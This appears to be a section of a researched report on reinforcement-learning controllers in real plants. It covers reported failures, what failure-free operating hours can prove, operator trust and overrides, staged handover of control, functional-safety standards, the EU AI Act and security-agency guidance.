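In several of the trials described earlier, the researchers reported failures. Faulty sensor readings interrupted the controller at Google and Trane's chiller plants, the MPC model at the Berkeley offices treated broken compressors as working, and the Berkeley test room overheated under its learned policy. The Darmstadt policy left the water too cool, and a supposedly safe search method stopped the beam at the Swiss accelerator. None of the researchers reported an injury or lasting damage. The failures at the chiller plants and the two Berkeley sites came at least partly from the data or equipment around the controller, or from conditions its training had barely covered.

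The month-long trial in the Indiana house had similar trouble. Mulayim and colleagues report that failures of outside software connections or the measurement system interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in total. Each failure took half a day to two days of work to fix. They also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where controllers often failed because of communication errors rather than faults in the algorithms.

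A lost command can do more harm to a controller that keeps learning than to one with a fixed model. Suppose the controller raises the setpoint from 18 °C to 20 °C, but the thermostat never receives the command. With a fixed model, the house only misses some heating. But if the software logs the command as carried out, a learning controller will train on an hour in which a higher setpoint apparently used no extra electricity and produced no extra warmth. Enough such hours would teach it that heating has little effect. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

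The controller also made the house less comfortable. A standard formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under RL, compared with 7% under the ordinary thermostat. Practitioners usually accept up to 10%. The controller could make the occupants chilly, but a fixed rule kept the house from getting dangerously cold by blocking any setpoint below 17 °C.

In a recent hotel project, tests found faults in an RL controller before it moved any valves. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller, which is designed for the chilled-water valves of 104 cooling and ventilation units. Since September 2026 it has run on live data, with its commands logged but never carried out. Tests showed that rewards were being calculated one step too early, which would have credited valve movements with the wrong results. They also showed that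 78 of the 104 units were reporting the controller as active while its commands were empty. An operator who trusted that status would have thought the controller was running most of the hotel's cooling.

Live operation revealed other problems. The fans in the guest-room units were always on in the training records but were off 23% of the time in the live data. An energy meter was also broken, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller's choices would save energy.

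Ali and colleagues warn of a fault that conventional controllers don't have. If a learning controller restarts without its saved policy, it may begin from random values and issue meaningless commands while all its status checks look normal. Their software therefore won't start if the saved file doesn't match the expected design.

They also limited how much one bad reading can change the neural network that learns every five minutes and forecasts the hotel's temperatures. After three sudden jumps of 3.3 to 5.1 °C in the readings, its forecasts recovered within 5 to 45 minutes. Slow drift is harder to catch because each reading looks plausible. Constant sensor errors and drift account for more than a quarter of faults in one widely used type of unit that controls the air supply to rooms, according to *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted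 Learning* (2021).

### Two failures of conventional automation

The next two cases involved no learning, so they are not evidence against it. They matter because a learning controller would depend on the same sensors and protection systems.

The first case comes from a trade magazine, not an official investigation. ES Magazine's *Building Automation* describes a building where the outdoor temperature sensor's reading drifted from about −8 °C to 18 °C on a freezing day. The controls ran the pumps for the heating coils only when the sensor read below 10 °C, so they switched the pumps off. The coils' valves opened fully, but without the pumps the coils couldn't warm the incoming air enough. Separate freeze detectors then shut down the air-handling units. The exhaust system wasn't linked to those units, so it kept running.

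A policy that relied on the same outdoor sensor could make the same mistake, and if it kept learning, it would also train on the false readings. The freeze detectors worked because they didn't depend on that sensor.

The second case is Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025, the country's worst in 15 years. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a failure in the protection system unexpectedly shut down the main transmission line between north and south. Further disconnections split the grid in two. The northern part, which has 30% of national demand, had been exporting power. It lost its supply because the voltage became unstable.

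The protection system started the blackout in Chile, yet developers of learning controllers often cite the protection systems beneath their controllers as a reason to allow a trial. A controller that acts every five minutes would be too slow to stop a failure like Chile's, and it would probably have no training data from a grid split in two.

### Why failures might not appear in public

Few learning controllers have run on real plants. A review cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found that only 11% of studies of RL for buildings had applied it in a real building. Most of the controllers that do run can change only a few settings. The policy at the Yokkaichi rubber plant, for example, moves two valves.

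Fallbacks reduce harm, but they also hide the policy's mistakes. Suppose a company reports a year without a breached limit. The policy may have made no serious errors, or the old rules may have taken over 20 times just before a limit would have been breached. Readers can't tell which happened unless the company also publishes how often the old rules took over and why.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private. The operating data from Yokkaichi, for example, remain unpublished.

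Operators also have few obligations to report. Nuclear power and civil aviation have established incident reporting systems, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds nothing comparable for AI on a wide scale. The EU's AI Act does require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI, including in critical infrastructure. Its definition, quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An overheated office or a successful fallback would not qualify. Voluntary reporting is a poor substitute. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* says that in healthcare it missed incidents and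 produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

The databases are also better at collecting other kinds of failure. The OECD monitor draws on mainstream news (OECD 2026, conference presentation), which rarely covers events such as a chiller tripping at night. An MIT analysis found that video, voice and image generators now account for about half the incidents reported to the AI Incident Database.

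Even a reported failure could be hard to find. Agarwal and Nene compared two large collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found that neither had a field for an incident's cause or severity. The AIAAIC Repository also included smog from gas turbines at an AI company's data centre, which was not a failure of any AI system.

These are reasons to expect few reports even if failures are fairly common, but they don't show that unreported failures exist. The simplest explanation for the lack of reported harm is that the controllers have been safe. How strongly the record supports this explanation depends on how many hours they have run.

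### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda n}.$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean run less likely than one in 20. Solving for it gives

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

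Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to two trials and two longer periods.

| Hours without a failure | Example | 95% upper bound on failures per year of operation |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | The first test at Yokkaichi | 31 |
| 2,000 | The policy in the Chinese data centre | 13 |
| 35,000 | Four years of continuous operation | 0.75 |
| 300,000 | About 34 years of continuous operation | 0.09 |

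An owner would need the operating hours in the last row to show a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. A hundred identical plants could collect 300,000 hours in about four months, if they all ran the same policy under a representative range of conditions and had the same failure rate.

The figure of 13 failures a year is an upper bound. The data-centre policy probably fails less often, but its 2,000 hours can't rule out that rate at this level of confidence. A policy that fails once a year would have an 80% chance of getting through 2,000 hours without a failure, and one that fails once a century would have a 99.8% chance. A clean trial is therefore only 1.25 times as likely with the much safer policy, so it is only weak evidence of the lower failure rate.

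The meaning of the bound also depends on what counts as a failure. Zhan and colleagues reported no breach of any safety or operating limit in those 2,000 hours, so the bound of 13 a year applies to breaches of limits such as 25 °C in the cold aisles. Meta lets the air supplied to its servers reach 30 °C, so a brief breach of 25 °C would not normally be dangerous. Breaching a comfort limit in an office is not dangerous either.

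A separate protection system can make the proof much easier. Suppose a breach becomes dangerous only if that system also fails, which happens once in 100 breaches. To keep dangerous failures below one per 100,000 hours, the owner then only has to show that breaches happen less than once per 1,000 hours. That takes 3,000 clean hours, or about four months. But the owner also needs evidence for the one-in-100 figure, and the protection system must not fail for the same reason as the controller. The shared master sensor at one of the Google and Trane plants would not have met that second condition.

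### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, but on real plants they often cluster. A heat wave, a power cut or a broken compressor can cause failures for days, while months of mild weather may never test the controller.

Suppose a policy is dangerous only in extreme heat, which occurs at the site for 50 hours a year. A 2,000-hour trial in spring would include no extreme heat. If a summer trial includes ten hours of it, the upper bound is 3/10 failures per hour in those conditions, or 15 a year, however many mild hours the trial also includes.

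The calculation also assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction *q*, the bound becomes

$$\lambda_{95} \approx \frac{3}{q\,n}.$$

If staff noticed half the breaches in the data centre, for instance, the bound would double to 26 a year. A trial that counts only the hours under the policy's control would also miss most failures if the fallback takes over just before they happen.

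The last assumption, that the policy doesn't change, is violated by retraining, because the hours run by an old policy are evidence only about that policy. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so each version ran for at most 24 hours. On its own record, the bound for one version is 3/24 failures per hour, or one every eight hours.

An owner could test the updating procedure instead, by counting updates rather than hours. Suppose each update has the same independent chance of producing a dangerous policy, and any danger shows up within a day. After 45 clean days with a new policy each day, the 95% upper bound on that chance is about 6.4%. At that bound, daily updates would produce about 23 dangerous policies a year. Independence is also doubtful, because successive updates share most of their data, so a drifting sensor can make many of them worse in the same way.

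Policies that are changed only rarely have the same problem on a longer timescale. At Yokkaichi, a new version replaced the first after the 840-hour test, so anyone who uses the full four-year record has to argue that the changes could not have introduced a new danger.

### Have the controllers simply been safe?

The longest documented runs of RL controllers total about 50,000 hours: some 35,000 at Yokkaichi, nearly 9,000 in the Nashville building, about 2,000 each in the Pittsburgh office and the Chinese data centre, and about 2,000 at the two Google and Trane plants combined. No one has reported a serious accident in any of these runs.

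If serious accidents happened once per 10,000 hours on average, the chance of none in 50,000 hours would be less than 1%. That rate is hard to reconcile with the record, unless somebody has concealed an accident. At one per 100,000 hours, the chance of none would be 61%, so we can't tell from the record whether the controllers have that accident rate or are much safer.

About 70% of these hours come from one distillation column, and the evidence that it has run without problems is a statement by a manager at the company that owns it. The total also leaves out Google's and Meta's data centres, because neither company has published the hours. Including them might strengthen the case for safety, but mostly for air and water cooling.

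Secrecy is also less likely to explain the absence of large accidents from the record than the absence of small ones. A chemical plant fire or a citywide blackout would probably lead to an official investigation, although the report might name a failed valve or relay without mentioning the controller. For example, Power Magazine's *Blackouts in 2025* attributes that year's major outages to causes such as unstable voltage, protection failures and extreme weather. A smaller incident, such as an overheated room or an overnight fallback, could easily stay private.

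Learning controllers have probably been safe enough to avoid frequent serious accidents while they had narrow authority and were backed by conventional protection. The record doesn't show how they would perform with less protection, and it contains very little information about near misses.

Grid batteries have a better record-keeping system. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, keeps the *BESS Failure Incident Database*, which compares the number of failures with the total battery capacity installed, so people can see whether the failure rate is rising or falling. A similar register for learning controllers would need to record how many hours each policy version ran, how often the fallback took over, and which limits were breached.

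## What do operators and regulators require before a learning controller may run?

An owner can usually install a learning controller in an office or data centre without asking a regulator, so the controller first has to satisfy the staff who run the plant. At hazardous sites, safety rules add conditions, most of which concern what happens when a controller fails rather than how it learns.

### Why operators may prefer automation to advice

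Google's data-centre operators first used software that only gave advice, then asked for it to take control. Gamble and Gao report that the recommendations had taught the operators some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out.

A recommendation every 15 minutes comes to 96 a day. If an operator needs three minutes to read, check and enter each one, this takes almost five hours a day. Checking is also hard to do well, because the software may have compared thousands of combinations of settings, while the operator sees only the one it chose and cannot quickly tell whether it is better than the current settings. Yet the operator remains responsible for the result. When the software applies the settings directly, staff still supervise, but they have to act only when something looks wrong.

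Advice can also be less effective when people have to carry it out. An operator may enter a setting ten minutes late, or accept one change and refuse another, which leaves the plant with a combination of settings that nobody chose.

On electricity grids, learning systems still usually advise human operators rather than act on their own. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for the people who run the Texas grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes such tools as at a very early stage in transmission control rooms and names GridOptions as one of the first in use. GridOptions gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, so they can compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single instruction. Comparing plans takes time, but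 a mistake on a transmission grid does far more harm than a poor cooling setpoint.

### What operators say, and what researchers have measured

In an interview that Yokogawa published, one employee of ENEOS Materials said they had no worries about the RL controller on the Yokkaichi distillation column, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the controller and return to normal operation. But another received several phone calls during the 35-day test from operators asking whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The staff said the operators later became comfortable with it, and that people could learn new techniques by watching it.

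These comments come from a supplier's customer page, and the people interviewed had won a company award for the project, but the phone calls are still informative. Operators who feel they need permission to stop a controller may stop it too late, so a site should state in writing that they can stop it without permission.

Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept even a policy that performs well if it runs the plant very differently from the familiar rules. This is an expectation, since they didn't survey the Darmstadt factory's operators or count overrides, but the calls at Yokkaichi are consistent with it.

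Measurements are scarce, and the closest come from other kinds of automation. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed maritime professionals about an assistant that helps ships avoid collisions. They were generally positive about the technology, with no clear difference in openness between older and younger people. Their trust stayed about the same across scenarios, while their ratings of the assistant's explanations varied more, which suggests that a better explanation doesn't necessarily change how much people trust a system. In written answers, they worried about unreliable AI, relying on it too much and losing expertise. The survey measured attitudes, which may differ from how they would act on a ship's bridge.

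Plants often leave even ordinary automatic controls unused. In 2002, Desborough and Miller of the automation company Honeywell reported on 26,000 PID loops in process plants and classed 36% as effectively open, for example because operators had switched them to manual. PID is simple and familiar, so unfamiliarity can't explain most of these cases. Many loops performed badly, and an operator who switches off a badly tuned controller may be making a sensible decision. Before treating an override as a problem of trust, an owner should find out whether the controller was wrong.

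Aviation offers a useful comparison for loss of skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation normally did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments.

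This matters at Yokkaichi because the column had no satisfactory automatic control before the RL policy. If the policy fails, people have to adjust the valves by hand again. Experienced operators no longer had to control the column around the clock, which Yokogawa (2022) counted as a safety benefit. This reduces fatigue and slips, but after four years some staff may have had little practice with manual control. Regular manual shifts would maintain the skill but use some extra steam.

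### Too little trust and too much

A controller that would save 10% saves only about 5% if operators distrust it and switch it off half the time. Like fallbacks, overrides can also hide a controller's weaknesses, especially if staff switch it off mainly on difficult days. A trial report should therefore include the number of overrides and the conditions in which they happened.

Too much trust can do more damage, and it can develop even when people start out careful. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, and an operator rejects 90% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. At 96 recommendations a day, a dangerous one arrives about every ten days. But in 1,000 recommendations, the operator will reject about 50 good ones and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones, so more than 98% of the rejections are unnecessary. Someone who sees those figures may reasonably conclude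 that checking is a waste of time.

Human approval is therefore a poor main defence against rare errors. Automatic limits should block the dangerous actions that engineers can describe in advance, leaving operators to look for problems the limits don't cover.

Whether it is worse for operators to trust the controller too little or too much depends on the plant. On a cooling plant with its own safety trips, too little trust mostly wastes electricity, and too much may lead to a warm building. On a transmission grid or a chemical reactor, failing to intervene could do far more harm than losing a few per cent of efficiency.

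### From watching to acting

The projects that reached direct control usually gave the controller authority in stages. The table combines their practice with the questions each stage leaves open.

| Stage | Evidence that supports moving on | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The controller calculates actions, but nobody applies them | The software runs without crashing, and experienced operators find its choices sensible, including for past emergencies | How the plant would respond |
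| The controller advises, and operators enter the settings | Operators accept most of the advice, and the readings respond as predicted | How the policy performs when nobody removes its mistakes |
| The controller acts within narrow limits | The plant stays within its limits with few fallbacks, and saves energy compared with alternating periods under the old rules | How the plant responds outside the narrow limits |
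| The controller acts within wider limits | The same results in other seasons and with heavier loads | How the policy handles rare events |

The companies at Yokkaichi published the questions they asked before handing control to the AI system. On past data, they asked whether its policy was stable and what it did in situations where problems had occurred. On live data, they asked whether the policy was stable, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They also planned how staff would respond if the system malfunctioned. They didn't publish pass marks, such as how many instructions the veterans had to approve.

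Asking experienced operators is a good way to catch foolish actions, but it also favours policies that behave as those operators would. An owner installs a learning controller partly to find something better. A reasonable compromise is to try an unfamiliar but apparently harmless action briefly while an operator watches, as Google's staff did in Iowa when they doubted the advice.

The people judging the Yokkaichi project were well informed but not independent. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the project. According to Yokogawa, a manager from each company had previously served on the committee that wrote guidelines for the ministry on assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety.

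Gamble and Gao planned to widen the narrow limits on Google's controller, but good performance within those limits gives little information about how the controller will perform outside them. Each widening is therefore a new experiment and should be small enough for staff to reverse.

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning a plant to conventional control, for example when the AI system's performance falls too low. Operators can agree on these thresholds more easily before installation than during a heat wave, when staff are busy and the controller's supporters want to keep it running.

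### Why the protection system stays separate

Functional safety means using sensors, logic and equipment such as shut-off valves to keep a dangerous machine or process safe. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for it, and IEC 61511 adapts the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

IEC 61511 separates the ordinary control system from the safety instrumented system, which shuts down part or all of the plant when a reading becomes dangerous. A learning controller that chooses setpoints would belong to the ordinary control system, along with the PID loops. The safety system must be independent enough that a fault in the ordinary controls can't disable it. In practice it usually has its own sensors, computer and valves.

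The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, a SIL 1 function reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, SIL 2 by 100 to 1,000, and SIL 3 by 1,000 to 10,000. If no other protection applies, the reduction a plant needs is

$$\text{required risk reduction}=\frac{\text{dangerous control failures per year}}{\text{tolerable accidents per year}} .$$

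Suppose a company tolerates one accident of a certain kind in 10,000 years. Under IEC 61511, it can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 times a year. The company must then reduce the risk by a factor of about 880, so a SIL 2 function can be enough. If a learning controller failed dangerously once a year, the company would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 3.

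The standard allows RL in ordinary control, but it requires the company to pay for stronger protection if the policy is unreliable. The operating records are too short to justify the lowest failure rate a company may assume. Demonstrating fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, as calculated earlier. A cautious safety engineer would therefore assume a higher rate or add automatic limits that don't depend on the policy.

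Putting a learning policy inside the safety system would be much harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above, and against software that reconfigures itself while running.

Safeguards that are nominally separate from the learning controller may not be fully independent of it. A fallback that uses the same sensor as the controller may act on the same wrong readings, as could have happened with the master sensor at one of the Google and Trane plants. A controller with permission to clear alarms or bypass a trip could also undo the protection. The building management system on the Daikin chillers can clear a freeze alarm over the network, so the learning controller's account should not have that permission.

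### Managing a controller that changes every day

Hazardous plants also have rules for changing equipment and procedures, because many changes that look harmless have side effects. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule applies to sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Before changing process technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, and who must authorise it. The employer must also tell and train the affected staff before the change takes effect. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt.

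A new version of the Yokkaichi policy fits this process. Engineers can test it, compare it with the old one, get it signed off and keep the old version in case the new one performs worse. A policy that retrains every day would need 365 reviews a year, and reviewers would soon stop reading the submissions. Treating each new policy as a like-for-like replacement would avoid the reviews, but only if somebody had specified which differences between policies matter.

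It is more practical to approve the updating procedure. The site would specify which sensors the policy may use, which settings it may change and how far, which tests every new version must pass, and when the software restores the previous version. The specification could include the cause-and-effect tests that Luo and colleagues used for their chiller models. Retraining within these bounds would need only an automatic record, while adding a sensor or widening a limit would need a full review. A court or an inspector might still decide that this does not satisfy a rule written for pumps and pipes.

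### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain EU product laws. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

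Most energy-saving controllers will probably fall outside the high-risk class, because the amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. The exclusion does not apply if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of how the Commission would classify systems.

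| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the building |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns a grid control room of a likely outage | No | Staff decide what to do, and other safeguards exist |
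| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | The safety systems work independently |

None of these examples is a controller that chooses setpoints for a working plant. A policy that saves electricity on a chiller plant, with separate freeze and pressure trips, resembles the systems outside the class. A policy that directly controls a city's voltage is harder to exclude from the class, because it acts on its own and a fault could cut off power to people who depend on that power.

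An owner would also have trouble telling the Commission's grid examples apart. The Commission includes a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability, but excludes one that detects anomalies for an operator to check.

The examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission opened for comment until 23 June 2026, before the EU adopted the amending law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, notes a further condition in the draft, that the government must have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a designated heating company but not at one without that designation. For homes, William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* concludes that most smart appliances fall outside the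 high-risk class if a failure would cause discomfort or higher bills rather than physical harm.

A high-risk controller would need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act also requires designers to help these people stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For critical infrastructure, the provider, rather than an outside body, generally carries out the conformity assessment, which is the formal check that the system meets the requirements.

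Two provisions deal directly with systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data the system later learns from. For example, a controller that wrongly predicts that running a third pump wastes electricity could stop running it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes caused by continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A vague promise that the system will improve isn't enough. Daily retraining is therefore allowed in principle if it was specified this way, much as a site could approve an updating procedure under its own change rules.

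The transition rules could discourage owners from improving the design of older controllers. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is less clear whether routine retraining could count as a significant change for older systems, because they never had a first assessment in which to specify planned changes.

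### Guidance from security agencies and rules for grids

The most specific government advice on AI in industrial control is the voluntary guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published in December 2025. It covers operational technology, the computers and equipment that monitor or control physical processes.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the system's response. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they recommend adding points where a person must intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. A supervisory controller that acts every five minutes could satisfy this if people approve changes to its limits and the plant stops it automatically when a threshold is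 crossed. If the agencies mean a person should approve every action, the Google operators' complaint about effort applies.

Before choosing AI, according to the guidance, owners should consider whether an established technology would do the job. It also tells owners to:

- keep an inventory of AI components and log their inputs and outputs under a separate identity
- require vendors to explain any AI in their products and let the operator disable it
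- train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, vibration or their own senses
- add failures of the AI system to existing safety and incident procedures

Some of the advice conflicts with how companies have built these controllers. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems permanent access to the network. Google's controller ran in the cloud and sent commands back to the plant. Running the policy on a computer at the site would avoid this conflict and keep the controller working when the internet connection fails.

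The agencies acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly cover ordinary computing rather than industrial equipment. They also consider it an open question whether current methods for explaining AI decisions are good enough for these plants. An owner who demands a full explanation of every action may therefore be asking for something no supplier can provide. Clear limits, a complete log and a tested fallback are easier to verify.

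In North America, NERC sets mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. They were not written with learning controllers in mind, but two of them would apply to the use of one. PER-003 requires certified people in the main real-time operating positions, so a learning controller could not simply replace the operator. CIP-010 requires grid companies to authorise and document changes to the software configuration of important control systems, and to test changes to the most critical systems before they go live. Installing a new controller would clearly count as a change. It is less clear whether loading new neural-network weights into the same program would also count, so a company that planned to retrain daily would need to settle this with its auditors first.

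### Should learning stop before installation?

A frozen policy is easier to vouch for because the tested version is the one that runs the plant. Operators can also get used to its behaviour, and every hour of service adds to the evidence about it. Bad readings from a faulty sensor can still cause a frozen policy to take the wrong action, but they can't change the policy itself.

The argument against freezing the policy is that the plant changes. Besides gradual wear, Lademann and colleagues mention new machines and new electricity tariffs, which may require engineers to update the simulator and retrain the policy. CISA and its partners list loss of accuracy over time as a risk of AI in industrial plants. They advise operators to keep refining models with new data but to validate them in simulation before use, which is difficult without a faithful simulator.

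To compare the options, suppose that a new policy saves 10% at first, but that the saving shrinks by half a percentage point a month as the plant changes. Retraining restores the full 10%, but one retrained policy in 100 has a serious fault, and the acceptance tests catch 90% of the faulty ones.

| Retraining | Average saving | Faulty policies installed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 7% | 0.001 |
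| Every three months | 9.25% | 0.004 |
| Every day | Almost 10% | 0.37 |

Quarterly retraining captures most of the benefit in this example. Switching to daily retraining adds less than one percentage point of savings and raises the number of faulty policies about ninetyfold, to roughly one every three years. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk of daily retraining, because each update changes the policy less and the next day's version might correct a fault. But if the fault comes from a drifting sensor, the next day's version will probably have it too.

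Faster retraining makes more sense when the plant changes quickly and mistakes do little harm, so it suits a house whose occupants change their habits better than a butadiene column. A controller that updates a few physical quantities within fixed ranges, as the MPC software at the Berkeley offices did each day, is also safer than one that rewrites its whole policy.

Neither a frozen policy nor one that retrains on a schedule handles sudden changes well. If a compressor fails at noon, a policy that retrains at midnight is as out of date as a frozen one, so the plant needs a fallback that works with the remaining equipment.

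For most costly or hazardous plants, it is better to keep the policy fixed between reviewed updates and monitor it for signs that the plant has changed. But a fixed policy produces records with the same weakness as those from the old fixed rules, so the next policy will have little new information to learn from unless engineers schedule some supervised experiments.
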